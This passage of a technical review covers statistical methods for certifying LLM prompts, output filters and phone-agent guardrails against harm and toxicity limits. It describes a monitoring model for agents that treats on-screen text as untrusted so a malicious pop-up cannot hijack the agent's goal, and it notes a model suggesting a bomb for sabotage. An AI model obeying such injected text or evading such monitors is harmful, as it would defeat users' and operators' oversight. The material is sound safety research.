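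The method also handles several limits at once, such as a harmful-output rate below 2% and a factual-error rate below 10%. The operator computes a p-value for each limit and uses the larger one. A prompt that breaks a limit can pass only if the p-value for that limit is small, which is already unlikely enough that she doesn't need to divide δ by the number of limits. In the example with 25 prompts and two losses, Bonferroni would need to correct for only 25 tests. Zollo and colleagues call for correcting for all 50, which gives a separate valid bound on every loss of every prompt and lets the operator add or compare these bounds.

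Farzaneh and Simeone show that a limit nobody tests can be broken often. They tuned a wireless network scheduler that had to keep the delays of two classes of users below separate limits. When they controlled only the first delay, the second exceeded its limit in 83 of 100 runs. When they controlled only the second, the first exceeded its limit in 87. Pareto testing kept both delays within their limits at the promised rate. Similarly, a prompt certified only for toxicity could exceed an operator's limit on some other kind of harm.

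Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues tested their method on ways of reducing the computation text classifiers need, such as skipping layers of the network or parts of the input. They found that it controlled several risks tightly and used less computation than their baselines. A method that discards most candidates helps most with settings like these, which can be combined in a huge number of ways. An operator with five prompts would probably lose more by splitting her data than she would gain by testing them in a better order.

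### Reliability graphs

When an operator tests prompts in a single sequence, one unlucky failure blocks every prompt after it. Reliability-graph Pareto testing, which Farzaneh and Simeone introduced in 2025, replaces the sequence with a branching graph. An arrow from one prompt to another means that the operator expects the first to be more reliable. Testing starts with the prompts expected to be most reliable and follows the arrows. When a prompt fails, the procedure skips its descendants and continues along other branches.

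The method draws the arrows from pairwise comparisons of the prompts. Some compare the prompts' p-values on the first part of the calibration data, and others are prior preferences, which may come from a person or another model. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model for ranking players from match results, combines the two into a score for each prompt. The method sorts the prompts into levels by score, then uses a regression to choose which prompts on one level should lead to which on the next. Bad prior preferences make the method less efficient, but they don't affect its guarantee.

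Farzaneh and Simeone tested this method on prompts for classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote 100 prompt templates of varying length, and the smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct classified the reviews. The loss was 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and the limit α was 0.2. They used 1,000 reviews to build the graph, 1,000 for the tests and another 1,000 to check the results. GPT-4 Turbo supplied the prior information by judging which of two templates was more likely to lead to a correct answer. From each certified set they deployed the shortest prompt, since providers charge by the length of the text.

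Over 100 random splits of the data, the graph method consistently found shorter prompts than either Learn then Test or ordinary Pareto testing, and all three met the error criterion. The result suggests a model's assessments of prompts can make certification more efficient. However, it comes from one task with a fairly generous limit on ordinary mistakes, which are much more common than harmful outputs.

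### A weaker promise

That experiment controlled the false discovery rate rather than the family-wise error rate. The false discovery rate is the expected share of bad prompts in the certified set, counted as zero when the set is empty. Farzaneh and Simeone capped it at 0.1, so on average at most a tenth of the certified prompts had an error rate above 20%.

Even when the false discovery rate is at most 10%, the deployed prompt can have more than a 10% chance of being bad. Suppose the procedure certifies ten prompts on every split, one of which exceeds the limit. The false discovery rate is exactly 10%, so the guarantee holds. But if the operator deploys the shortest certified prompt, and that is always the bad one, the operator deploys a bad prompt every time.

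This matters in practice when the operator chooses the shortest certified prompt. The graph in the experiment reflects an expectation that longer, more detailed prompts are more reliable. If that expectation is right, the shortest certified prompt is more likely than average to have a false certificate. An operator who drew a prompt at random from the certified set would be safe, because her chance of drawing a bad one equals the false discovery rate. A procedure that never certifies more than one prompt is safe for the same reason. If the set never holds more than s prompts, the chance that it contains a bad one is at most s times the false discovery rate. For ten prompts and a rate of 0.1, that bound is 1, so it guarantees nothing.

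Farzaneh and Simeone's theorem about choosing freely from the certified set requires family-wise control. For the film reviews, they report prompt length and the false discovery rate, but not how often the shortest prompt broke the limit. Any such violations were probably small. With 1,000 test reviews, a prompt with a true error rate of 25% has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing a single test at the 10% level, so a falsely certified prompt's error rate would almost certainly have been only slightly above the 20% limit.

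The false discovery rate suits an operator who will deploy all the certified prompts, say one in each of 50 products, and can accept that a few of them are over the limit. It also lets her certify more prompts. The usual procedure, from Benjamini and Hochberg, compares the smallest p-value with δ/m, the second smallest with 2δ/m and so on, and certifies every prompt up to the last one that meets its threshold. Its basic guarantee assumes that the p-values are independent, which they aren't when the prompts are tested on the same queries. A version that allows any dependence divides all the thresholds by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, or about 5.2 for 100 prompts, which can remove much of the gain in certified prompts.

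An operator who will deploy one prompt should control the family-wise error rate instead. Learn then Test does this with Bonferroni or Holm's procedure, and Pareto testing does it with a fixed sequence. If she prefers to search with a reliability graph, she can choose the shortest prompt from the results and test it alone on fresh data. In the film-review example, with δ = 10%, she could certify that prompt if it misclassified at most 183 of 1,000 new reviews.

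## Can a guarantee cover the worst outputs as well as the average?

Most of the certificates so far limit an average. An operator whose judge gives graded scores may care more about the worst outputs, which can differ a great deal between two prompts with the same average. Here are made-up toxicity scores for ten outputs under each of two prompts, sorted from best to worst.

| Prompt | Scores | Mean |
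|---|---|---|
| A | 0.03, 0.03, 0.04, 0.04, 0.05, 0.05, 0.06, 0.06, 0.07, 0.07 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.40 | 0.05 |

Suppose for now that these ten outputs are all the traffic, so there is no sampling error. The value at risk at 80% is the loss that 80% of outputs do not exceed. Here that is the eighth score, which is 0.06 for A and 0.02 for B. The conditional value at risk at 80% is the average loss over the worst 20% of outputs. Here those are the last two, which average 0.07 for A and 0.22 for B.

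Prompt B is therefore better by the first measure and three times worse by the second. Value at risk does not depend on how high the scores are beyond the chosen quantile. If B's worst score rose from 0.40 to 1.00, its value at risk would stay at 0.02, while its conditional value at risk would rise to 0.52. Conditional value at risk is never lower than value at risk at the same level, so a limit on it also limits value at risk.

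Neither measure adds much when every loss is 0 or 1. If 1% of outputs are harmful, the value at risk at 95% is 0, and the conditional value at risk is 1% divided by 5%, or 0.2. An operator with a yes-or-no judge can get the same information from the harmful-output rate.

When scores are graded, a bound on the mean gives only a weak bound on the upper percentiles. If the mean toxicity is at most 0.05, then at most 7.5% of outputs can score above 0.67, because a larger share would push the mean past 0.05. This guarantees that the 92.5th percentile is at or below 0.67, which is too weak for an operator who wants it below 0.05.

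### Bounding every quantile at once

A limit on one quantile is equivalent to a limit on a rate. The 92.5th percentile is at most 0.05 exactly when no more than 7.5% of outputs score above 0.05. So the operator can count each output above 0.05 as a failure and apply the exact binomial method. With 3,500 outputs and δ = 5%, she can certify the prompt if at most 236 (6.7%) fail.

This doesn't work for conditional value at risk, which depends on all the losses beyond the quantile. Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Risk Control*, solved the problem by bounding the whole distribution of losses first. They consider any risk of the form

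risk = ∫ ψ(p) Q(p) dp, with p running from 0 to 1,

where Q(p) is the loss at quantile p and ψ is a set of non-negative weights that integrate to 1. Equal weights everywhere give the mean. Putting all the weight at one quantile gives value at risk, and spreading it evenly over the top 5% gives conditional value at risk at 95%. Because the weights can't be negative, anyone who has an upper bound on every quantile can put those bounds into the formula and get an upper bound on the risk.

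To bound the quantiles, the operator sorts her n calibration losses. For each loss, some share of all traffic scores at or below it. She doesn't know these shares, but she knows how they vary from one calibration set to another. If no two losses are equal, the shares behave like n random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and then sorted, whatever the distribution of the losses. Ties can only make the shares larger.

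Before seeing any data, she can therefore work out a floor for each share such that all n shares are above their floors with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose the floor for the 3,310th smallest loss is 92.5%. Then at least 92.5% of traffic has a loss at or below that value, so the 92.5th percentile is no higher than that value. For percentiles above the last floor, she knows only that no loss exceeds 1.

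The simplest floors come from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which is closely related to the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The floor for the i-th smallest loss is

i/n − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

The square root is the same margin as in Hoeffding's bound on the mean. With n = 3,500 and δ = 5%, it is about 0.021. The operator can therefore bound the 92.5th percentile of loss in her traffic by the 94.6th percentile in her sample, which is often good enough. But she can guarantee only that at least 97.9% of outputs have losses no larger than the largest in her sample. The other 2.1% could have losses as high as the maximum of 1. Even if all 3,500 sampled outputs had zero loss, her bound on the conditional value at risk at 95% would be 0.41.

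This margin is the same everywhere, although the shares near the top vary much less than those in the middle. With 3,500 outputs, the share of traffic at or below the largest calibration loss varies about 30 times less between calibration sets than the share at or below the median. Berk–Jones bands, named after a 1979 test, account for this difference. The share at or below the i-th smallest loss follows a beta distribution with parameters i and n − i + 1. In a Berk–Jones band, every floor has the same small chance of being too high, set so that the probability of at least one floor being too high is δ. The floors are therefore closer to the sample in the tails than in the middle.

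The table compares the two bands for 3,500 outputs at δ = 5%. The Berk–Jones figures are approximate.

| Band | Sample percentile that bounds the 92.5th | Percentile beyond which the bound is 1 | Bound on conditional value at risk at 95% if every loss is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 94.6th | 97.9th | 0.41 |
| Berk–Jones | 93.9th | 99.8th | 0.04 |

No distribution-free method could bring the last figure below 0.017, because 3,500 scores of zero can't rule out a prompt whose outputs score 1 just under 0.09% of the time. Bounding the tail therefore requires the same sample sizes as bounding rare harms.

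Snell and colleagues also introduced a truncated version of the Berk–Jones band. An operator who cares only about quantiles above 90% doesn't need floors on the lower quantiles, and dropping those floors lets her raise the remaining ones slightly.

One experiment compared the bands on labelling objects in photographs, over 1,000 random trials at δ = 5%. For conditional value at risk, the average upper bound on the loss was 0.971 with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov band, 0.453 with the Berk–Jones band and 0.419 with the truncated band. The measured loss was about 0.21, so even the lowest bound was about twice the actual loss. For a single quantile, the Berk–Jones band gave a bound of 0.179 and a method designed for that quantile alone gave 0.166, while actual losses were a little over 0.13.

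A band gives a slightly looser bound on a single quantile because it covers every choice of weights at the same time. If a regulator later asks about the 90th percentile instead of the 95th, or about the average of the worst tenth, the operator can answer without new outputs. The correction for several prompts still applies, so with 20 prompts and an overall δ of 5%, the operator computes each band at 0.25%.

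### Toxicity in a chatbot

Zollo and colleagues used this method to choose a prompt for a chatbot built on Flan-T5-XXL, a model with 11.3 billion parameters. The queries came from a dataset Anthropic had collected to train helpful and harmless assistants. Detoxify, an open-source classifier, scored each output for six kinds of toxicity, such as threats and insults, and the highest score was the loss. A second model scored how helpful each answer was.

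Zollo and colleagues started with 20 candidate prompts and 3,500 calibration queries. They wanted the most helpful prompt whose toxicity was at most 0.05 at the 92.5th percentile, with δ = 5%. They computed a Berk–Jones bound for each prompt, discarded the prompts whose bound was too high, and picked the remaining prompt with the highest average helpfulness.

The most helpful of the 20 prompts, which told the chatbot to provide accurate information, share wisdom and be friendly, did not pass. On a separate test set, its 92.5th percentile was above the limit of 0.05. The certified prompt, which told the chatbot to focus on spreading positivity, sharing knowledge and being kind, stayed below the limit. Neither prompt told the chatbot to refuse anything, so an operator could hardly have predicted from the wording which one would be safer.

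Zollo and colleagues also show the output at the 92.5th percentile of toxicity under each prompt. Under the most helpful prompt, a user asked how to sabotage a roller coaster so that everyone would die, and the model suggested a bomb. Under the certified prompt, the output was a harmless answer about honky-tonk music, and the model refused the roller-coaster query when given it. These are single examples, but they make the toxicity scale easier to interpret. About 7.5% of outputs under the most helpful prompt scored at least as high as the bomb suggestion.

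The experiment used models available in 2023, which are much weaker than current ones, so it gives little idea of how much two prompts for a current chatbot would differ. The method does not depend on the model. The experiment does show that an operator who chooses by average helpfulness can end up with a prompt that exceeds her limit, even when the candidates look almost interchangeable.

The certificate also sets no limit on 7.5% of outputs, so at 50,000 queries a day, 3,750 outputs could have any toxicity score up to 1. To get some control over these, an operator could instead limit the conditional value at risk, which here is the average loss over the worst 7.5% of outputs. If that average is at most 0.2, then at most 1.5% of all outputs can score 1. The operator could compute this bound from the Berk–Jones band she already has, though a prompt that met the original limit might well fail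 this one.

### Uneven losses

Another kind of risk is how unevenly losses fall on users. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, is 0 if every output has the same loss and approaches 1 if a few outputs account for all of it. In the opening example it is 0.16 for prompt A and 0.80 for prompt B. Zollo and colleagues bounded it for prompts that told Falcon-40B-Instruct, an open model, to summarise patients' medical questions for doctors. The loss was one minus ROUGE-L, a score for how closely a summary's wording matches that of one written by a person. They used 500 calibration questions and a limit of 0.33 on the coefficient, and needed both lower and upper bounds on the quantiles. The prompt with the best average summaries did not pass. The best prompt that passed had a somewhat worse average but spread its losses more evenly. The measure is useful when an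 operator doesn't know, or may not use, her users' race or sex. But a prompt that gave everyone equally bad summaries would have a coefficient of 0, so she also needs a limit on the average loss. Even with a low coefficient, the worst summaries could all go to the same group of patients.

### Calibrating a filter for tail risk

An operator can also control the tail by filtering outputs, without changing the prompt. In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) calibrate such a filter. Their system generates several candidate answers to a query, and a classifier scores each one for toxicity. The system keeps the answers that score below a cut-off and may send the user any of them. If none is left, it declines to answer. The operator adjusts only the cut-off.

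The classifier's scores are easy to compute but may not agree with human ratings, so Chen and colleagues define the loss by the human ratings. For each calibration query, people rate all the candidate answers. The loss at a given cut-off is the worst rating among the answers that the filter would keep, or 0 if it would keep none. Because the loss uses the worst rating, the bound holds whichever of the remaining answers the system sends, and loosening the cut-off can never lower the loss.

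For each cut-off, the operator estimates the conditional value at risk directly from her sample. At 90% with 6,000 calibration queries, this is the average of the 600 largest losses. She then adds a margin for sampling error,

z · σ̂ / √n,

where z is 1.645 for δ = 5% and σ̂ is an estimate of how much the tail average varies. To get σ̂, she replaces every loss below the 90th percentile of her sample with the loss at that percentile, takes the standard deviation and divides it by 0.1. Starting from the strictest cut-off, she loosens the filter until the estimate plus the margin would exceed her limit. Since the risk can only rise along the way, she doesn't need to divide δ by the number of cut-offs, for much the same reason as in fixed-sequence testing.

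The margin is smaller than a band's because it covers only the summary she has chosen, but it relies on the normal approximation, which becomes accurate only as n grows. Chen and colleagues promise finite-sample guarantees in their introduction, but they prove only that the chance of success approaches at least 1 − δ as the calibration set grows. A Berk–Jones band gives a stronger guarantee because it holds at every sample size.

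Chen and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 text openings from a dataset designed to elicit toxic continuations, with 40 responses to each from LLaMA 2 7B. They used 60% of the openings for calibration and the rest for testing. The original Detoxify classifier rated the outputs in place of human raters, and versions of it that they had retrained on skewed data served as the imperfect classifier. They set limits between 0.15 and 0.35 on the average toxicity of the worst 50%, 25% and 10% of outputs.

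The new method and both kinds of band kept the average tail loss on the test data within the limits. The new method came closest to the limits, so it rejected fewer answers and the system needed fewer attempts to find one it could send. Its advantage grew as the tail became smaller. The system also needed fewer attempts when the imperfect classifier agreed better with the stand-in for human raters. A poor classifier therefore increases the number of attempts but doesn't invalidate the guarantee.

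Chen and colleagues suggest that a deployed system could keep generating answers until one passes, but this differs slightly from the procedure they calibrated. In calibration, a query with no passing candidate counts as a refusal with a loss of 0, whereas a system that keeps generating would eventually answer it, perhaps badly. To keep the guarantee, an operator should generate candidates as in calibration and decline to answer if none passes.

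With about 6,000 calibration queries, the normal approximation is probably good. Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, tried the same method with only 200 calibration points on three tasks, including finding polyps in medical images and recognising emotions in text. They set δ to 10%, so the loss on the test data should have been within the limit in at least 90% of trials. It was within the limit in only about 84% of trials on each task.

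Much of that shortfall may come from checking the limit against the loss on 500 test points, which has its own sampling error. A method that kept the true risk within the limit in exactly 90% of trials would pass this check in only about 86%. The remaining gap of about two percentage points is still a reason for caution with small samples, but the approximation seems less bad than the raw figure suggests.

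The Berk–Jones band had the opposite problem in these trials. It succeeded every time but was too conservative. On the photograph-labelling task, with a limit of 0.4 on the conditional value at risk, its actual loss averaged about 0.33 below the limit. The method Shi and colleagues propose came within about 0.08 of the limit and still succeeded in 96% of trials. It needed an average of 3.3 labels per photograph, compared with 6.8 for the band.

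The method extends the rank argument from one new output to many. The n sorted calibration losses divide the range from 0 to 1 into n + 1 intervals. If m new losses are drawn from the same distribution, every way of dividing them among the intervals is equally likely. The operator simulates many such divisions, rounds each new loss up to the top of its interval, and computes the risk for each division. The bound is the 1 − δ quantile of these simulated risks. When m = 1 and the risk is the mean loss, averaging the simulated risks instead of taking a quantile gives conformal risk control.

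Shi and colleagues state that the bound is valid for any sample size. One step in the proof is difficult because the divisions are equally likely only before anyone has seen the calibration losses. The method dates from September 2026, and until others have checked the proof, an operator who needs a firm guarantee is safer with a Berk–Jones band. The new bound covers the next m outputs, so an operator who uses it has to choose m to suit the claim she wants to make.

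### Training against the worst outputs

Developers can also try to improve the worst outputs by changing the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a model to produce answers that score well on a reward model, which is trained on people's preferences. The usual objective is the average reward, so many good answers can make up for a few terrible ones. Risk-averse versions train the model to raise the average reward of its worst answers, which is the conditional value at risk of the reward.

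Earlier methods fixed the share of worst answers during training, for instance the worst 10%. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train one model on many different shares, so the operator can choose how cautious it should be when deploying it. They found that feeding the chosen share directly into the model's parameters gave more reliable control than writing it into the model's input text.

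Training of this kind doesn't produce a certificate. Liu and colleagues prove that their training procedure converges and that, under certain assumptions, a model that is nearly optimal at the settings used in training is also nearly optimal at settings in between. A nearly optimal model could still far exceed an operator's limit if no model of that kind can do better. The objective also differs from the tail risk of the operator's traffic, because it takes the worst answers to each query separately and then averages over queries. If 1% of queries always lead to harmful output, they get only 1% of the weight in that average but all of the weight in the conditional value at risk at 99%.

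Fine-tuning and calibration therefore work best together, because fine-tuning may lower the tail risk and calibration can establish whether it is low enough. An operator can treat the fine-tuned model at each setting as another candidate, alongside her prompts, and compute a band for it on queries not used in training.

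## What can be certified when no prompt meets the target?

If none of an operator's prompts meets the target, Prompt Risk Control returns an empty set, which Zollo and colleagues name as a key limitation of their method. They illustrate the problem by having Llama 2 7B chat, a small open model, summarise news articles from two standard datasets. The summaries had ROUGE-L scores of about 0.15 to 0.20, so the losses were about 0.80 to 0.85 out of a maximum of 1. The upper bounds on the loss, especially those for the worst summaries, were too close to 1 to be of much use. Zollo and colleagues suggest that an organisation in this position should improve the model until it gets a reasonable bound before deploying it.

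An empty set can result from too little data, even when some prompts meet the target. A prompt with a true harmful-output rate of 1.5% is within a limit of 2%, but with 1,000 queries and δ = 5% it passes only about 27% of the time. With 5,000 queries it would pass about 84% of the time. If the true rate is 3%, more data will only make it clearer that the prompt is over the limit.

An operator whose prompts really are over the limit can also keep the best one and add a control, such as a filter like the one Chen and colleagues calibrated for toxicity, or a rule that the system declines to answer when its confidence is low. She then uses the calibration set to decide how strict the control should be. This is practical for operators who rent a model and can't retrain it.

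### Setting a filter with conformal risk control

Suppose the operator's best prompt produces 30 harmful outputs on 1,000 calibration queries. A classifier gives each output a danger score between 0 and 1, and the filter replaces any output scoring above a cut-off with a standard refusal. The judge grades all 1,000 outputs, including those the filter would withhold, but a withheld output counts as a loss of 0. The table shows made-up results for five settings.

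| Filter withholds scores above | Outputs withheld | Harmless outputs withheld | Harmful outputs released |
|---|---|---|---|
| no filter | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4 | 24 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 14 | 19 |
| 0.6 | 80 | 62 | 12 |
| 0.4 | 200 | 177 | 7 |

Conformal risk control, the method of Angelopoulos and colleagues, takes the least strict setting at which

n/(n+1) × (average loss on the calibration set) + 1/(n+1) ≤ α.

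When every loss is 0 or 1, the left side is the number of harmful outputs released, plus one, divided by n + 1. With n = 1,000 and α = 2%, 19 harmful outputs give 20/1,001, just under 2%, and 20 give 21/1,001, just over 2%. The operator can therefore release at most 19 harmful outputs, and she sets the cut-off at 0.8.

The proof uses the same shuffling argument as conformal prediction. If the operator could also see the graded output for the next query, she would have 1,001 graded outputs. She would then pick the least strict cut-off at which the average loss over all 1,001 is at most α. Her choice wouldn't depend on their order, and because they are exchangeable, the next query is equally likely to be any of them. So the expected loss on the next query at this cut-off is at most α.

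She can't see the last loss, but she knows it is at most 1, so the formula adds 1 to her total, as if the next output were sure to be harmful. Any cut-off that passes under this assumption would pass with the real loss too, so her cut-off is at least as strict as the one she would choose if she could see that loss. A stricter cut-off never raises the loss on any query, so her expected loss is also at most α. The argument also requires a strictest setting that is sure to meet the limit. A filter has one because it can withhold everything.

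The rule keeps the expected loss close to the limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss is at least α − 2/(n+1), which is 1.8% here, if the queries are independent, the classifier's scores have no ties and the unfiltered rate is well above the limit. When they labelled objects in photographs, with 4,000 calibration images and a limit of 0.1, the average loss over 1,000 random splits was 0.0996.

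This guarantee is an average over calibration sets, so roughly half of operators who follow the rule could end up slightly above 2%. An operator who wants the high-probability guarantee at δ = 5% can release at most 12 harmful outputs, so she would set the cut-off at 0.6 and withhold 80 outputs instead of 25. She can test the cut-offs from strictest to loosest without dividing δ among them. If the filter releases no harmful outputs, the averaged guarantee needs 49 queries for a limit of 2%, and the high-probability guarantee needs 149.

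### Why prompts need a different method

The proof fails if a stricter setting can raise the loss on some queries. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss can then come as close to 1 as you like, whatever α is.

The 200 drafts from the earlier example, each with a true rate of 3%, show how this happens. With 500 queries and a limit of 2%, the formula accepts any draft with at most nine harmful outputs, so it would accept the best-scoring draft, which has only five or six by luck. But that draft's expected loss on the next query is 3%, the same as every other draft's. If the operator could see the next graded output, she might pick a different draft, and neither draft would be a stricter version of the other. Choosing among prompts therefore requires hypothesis tests, as in Learn then Test.

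The loss must not rise on any query as the prompts get stricter, so ordering the prompts from strict to permissive isn't enough. A prompt that causes more refusals overall can still produce a harmful answer to a query that got a safe answer under a looser prompt.

Angelopoulos and colleagues propose replacing the loss at each setting with the largest loss at that setting or any stricter one. In the earlier example, prompts A to E led to 5, 8, 9, 11 and 16 harmful outputs in 1,000. Suppose the operator adds "refuse everything" as the strictest setting and fixes the order before seeing the data. If every query that leads to harm under one prompt also does so under all the looser ones, the counts don't change and even E passes, since 16 is below 19. If no two prompts fail on the same query, the counts become 5, 13, 22, 33 and 49, and only A and B pass. The method is valid for any list, but it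 is useful only when the losses already come close to falling steadily as the settings get stricter.

A control on outputs can break the condition too. If the system generates a new answer whenever the filter rejects one, a stricter cut-off could reject a harmless answer and lead to a harmful replacement. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) deals with a similar problem in reducing false claims. The model writes several answers to a query, and a second model gives each claim a confidence rating. An answer's score is the product of its claims' ratings, and the system picks at random among the answers that score above a cut-off.

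Suppose three answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and only the first contains a false claim. The chance of sending the false answer is one third at a cut-off of 0.6, one half at 0.75 and certain at 0.85, because the stricter cut-offs remove only correct answers. Emmenegger and colleagues apply the same repair to the loss. They also add the option of declining to answer, which always passes the cut-off, so a safe choice is always available.

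They tested the method on writing biographies and solving mathematics problems, and report that the repair made it only negligibly more cautious. The answers were more useful than those from an earlier approach that deletes doubtful claims from finished answers. The losses in these experiments were false claims, so the results don't show how much caution the repair would add if the loss were harm. A classifier's scores might follow the judge's grades less closely in that case.

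### How much must be withheld

In the filter example, the 2% limit applied to all queries, including those the system refused. An operator may prefer to limit the rate of harmful answers among those her users receive. If she withheld two thirds of outputs at random, harmful answers would fall from 3% to 1% of all queries but would still make up 3% of the answers released.

For a limit on released answers, Kotte derives a minimum share of answers that any system must withhold. Let μ be the risk without withholding, and suppose it exceeds α. If the system withholds a share w of answers, the released ones can contribute at most α(1 − w) to the total risk. The withheld ones can contribute at most w, because no loss exceeds 1. Together they must account for all of μ, so

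μ ≤ α(1 − w) + w, which gives w ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

With a harmful-output rate of 3% and a limit of 1%, this floor is 0.02/0.99, or about 2%. At 50,000 queries a day, the system would have to withhold about 1,010 answers. Only a filter that never withholds a harmless answer could reach the floor.

Real filters also withhold some harmless answers. If a share q of the withheld answers are harmful, the operator has to withhold (μ − α)/(q − α) of all answers. If q is 20%, that is 10.5% of answers, or about 5,300 a day, of which about 4,200 are harmless. If the filter is no better than chance, q is 3% and the operator has to withhold every answer.

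Kotte also gives a tighter floor for graded losses whose maximum, M, is below 1. This floor is (μ − α)/(M − α), because withholding an answer removes less risk when the maximum loss is lower. For a mean toxicity of 0.03, a limit of 0.01 and a maximum of 0.4, the system must withhold at least 5.1% of answers.

The algebra is simple, as Kotte acknowledges, but an operator can use it before she builds anything. She estimates the base risk and calculates the floor. If the floor is higher than the risk she can accept, no classifier or statistical bound will help, and she needs a better model or a looser limit.

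Kotte's June 2026 preprint examines how often this happens across six open-weight models, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, and eight datasets. Each of the 716 configurations combines a model, a dataset, a confidence score and a strict limit of at most 20%. The risk among released answers does not necessarily fall as the cut-off tightens, so Kotte tests the cut-offs in a fixed order, starting with the strictest, to obtain a high-probability guarantee.

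Betting certified more than Hoeffding's bound or empirical Bernstein, but it still failed on almost 89% of the configurations. Of its 80 successes, 72 came from the 88 configurations with low-variance losses. On average across models, only one dataset had variance that low. Its task was to extract structured records from text, and its base risk was about 3%. On NQ Open, a set of factual questions, the base risk was about 80%. To meet a 10% limit on NQ Open, a system would have to withhold at least 78% of its answers, and no method certified anything at that limit.

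None of the configurations that passed exceeded its limit on test data in the main run, and over five random splits only 1 of the 409 certified by betting did. Larger models had lower base risks. In one family, the average fell from 49% at 3 billion parameters to 36% at 14 billion. This supports Zollo and colleagues' advice to improve the model first.

The study has a single author and measured accuracy, not harm. Its error rates of 30% to 80% are far above the harmful-output rates of most chatbots, so an operator with a 3% rate and a 1% limit has a much lower floor. The operator is more likely to struggle to find a classifier that can pick out the few harmful outputs. Kotte's confidence scores varied widely in how well they picked out wrong answers. The best general score measured how often the model gave the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. It ranked a wrong answer as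 less reliable than a right one up to 82% of the time on factual questions, but only 60% of the time on science and mathematics questions, compared with 50% for random guessing.

### A control for phone agents

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal risk control to limit harmful actions by agents that operate phone apps. At each step, the agent proposes an action such as tapping a button or typing text. A second model, the Guardian, scores the action's risk from 0 to 1, given the user's goal, the screen and recent steps. The agent carries out the action if the score is at or below a threshold. Otherwise a third model, the Diagnostician, decides whether to abort, ask the user to confirm or have the agent reconsider. The Guardian and the Diagnostician both treat text on the screen as untrusted evidence, so that a malicious pop-up can't change the goal.

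The loss is 1 if the agent carries out a harmful action under the threshold, and 0 otherwise. Raising the threshold can only raise this loss, so the formula applies. The formula averages over all the actions the agent proposes, not just those it carries out, although Feng and colleagues write that a 1% limit means at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful on average. If the agent carries out only half of the proposed actions, up to 2% of those it carries out could be harmful.

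In a test on 1,075 held-out steps with a limit of 5%, the formula gave a threshold of 0.952. The agent carried out 89.95% of the steps, and 2.42% of all steps were both harmful and carried out. This rate is normally close to the limit, so a rate less than half the limit suggests that the test steps were easier than the calibration steps or that many scores were tied.

In another comparison, designed to test the Diagnostician, the harm rate at the same threshold was 5.67%, above the limit, and the agent carried out 93.30% of the steps. The most likely explanation is that these figures include actions the Diagnostician allowed after the Guardian had stopped them. The calibration rule counts every stopped action as harmless, so the guarantee doesn't cover stopped actions that are later allowed. To cover the whole system, an operator has to include those actions in the loss.

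Feng and colleagues also wrote 150 harmful tasks for a new benchmark, Phone-Harm. Their system carried out harmful actions on 4.37% of steps, compared with 3.58% for AutoGLM, a phone agent run without added control. AutoGLM carried out 44% of steps and their system 80%, so the harm rates are not directly comparable. The paper calls this share the "goal achievement rate", although it doesn't measure whether the agent completed the task. On 20 harmless tasks from another benchmark, their system completed eight and AutoGLM six, a difference that could easily be chance.

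For agents, a per-step limit can also seem stricter than it is. If 1% of steps are harmful and the steps are independent, a 20-step task has an 18% chance of including at least one harmful step. An operator who cares about whole tasks should count each task as one observation and give it a loss of 1 if any step is harmful.

### The cost of refusing harmless requests

Conformal risk control limits harm but not refusals, so the operator has to measure the refusals separately.

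In the filter example, tightening the cut-off from 0.8 to 0.6 prevents seven more harmful outputs and withholds 48 more harmless ones, or about seven for each harmful output prevented. Tightening it again to 0.4 prevents only five more and withholds another 115, or 23 for each. Withholding 23 harmless outputs is probably too many to prevent one rude reply, but it is justified to prevent usable instructions for a weapon. With the cut-off at 0.4, however, a product that handles 50,000 queries a day would refuse almost 9,000 harmless requests daily, and many users might switch to a product with no filter.

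How often CORA interrupts can depend heavily on the traffic. On 150 harmless Phone-Harm tasks, it called the Diagnostician in only 0.42% of steps. On MobileRisk, a benchmark of recorded phone sessions, it wrongly flagged 53.9% of the safe cases and caught 76.5% of the unsafe ones. At those rates, if 3% of cases were unsafe, only about one flag in 24 would be correct. An operator who saw only the Phone-Harm result would badly underestimate the interruptions on traffic like MobileRisk.

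A milder response makes each mistake less harmful. Asking the user to confirm a payment takes a few seconds, whereas refusing it may make the product useless. This works when an agent might misunderstand its user, but not when the user asks for something harmful.

The least strict setting that the formula allows may also be looser than the operator wants. In the test with 1,075 steps, a fixed threshold of 0.9 let the agent carry out 957 steps, 20 of them harmful. The calibrated threshold of 0.952 allowed ten more steps, six of them harmful. Few operators would accept six harmful actions in exchange for four harmless ones, even if the loss stayed well below the limit. The operator can choose a stricter setting than the formula gives, even after looking at the calibration data, and keep the guarantee, because a stricter setting never raises the loss.

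## Does a low certified loss mean few harmful outputs?

Every bound so far limits the loss that the judge assigns, which can differ from the actual harm when the judge is a classifier that makes mistakes. Suppose a classifier misses 30% of harmful outputs and never flags a harmless one, and an operator certifies that it flags at most 1.5% of outputs under her prompt. Because the classifier catches only 70% of harmful outputs, the true harmful-output rate could be as high as 1.5%/0.7, or about 2.1%, which is over her limit of 2%. A larger calibration set wouldn't help, because the classifier would miss the same share of harmful outputs in it.

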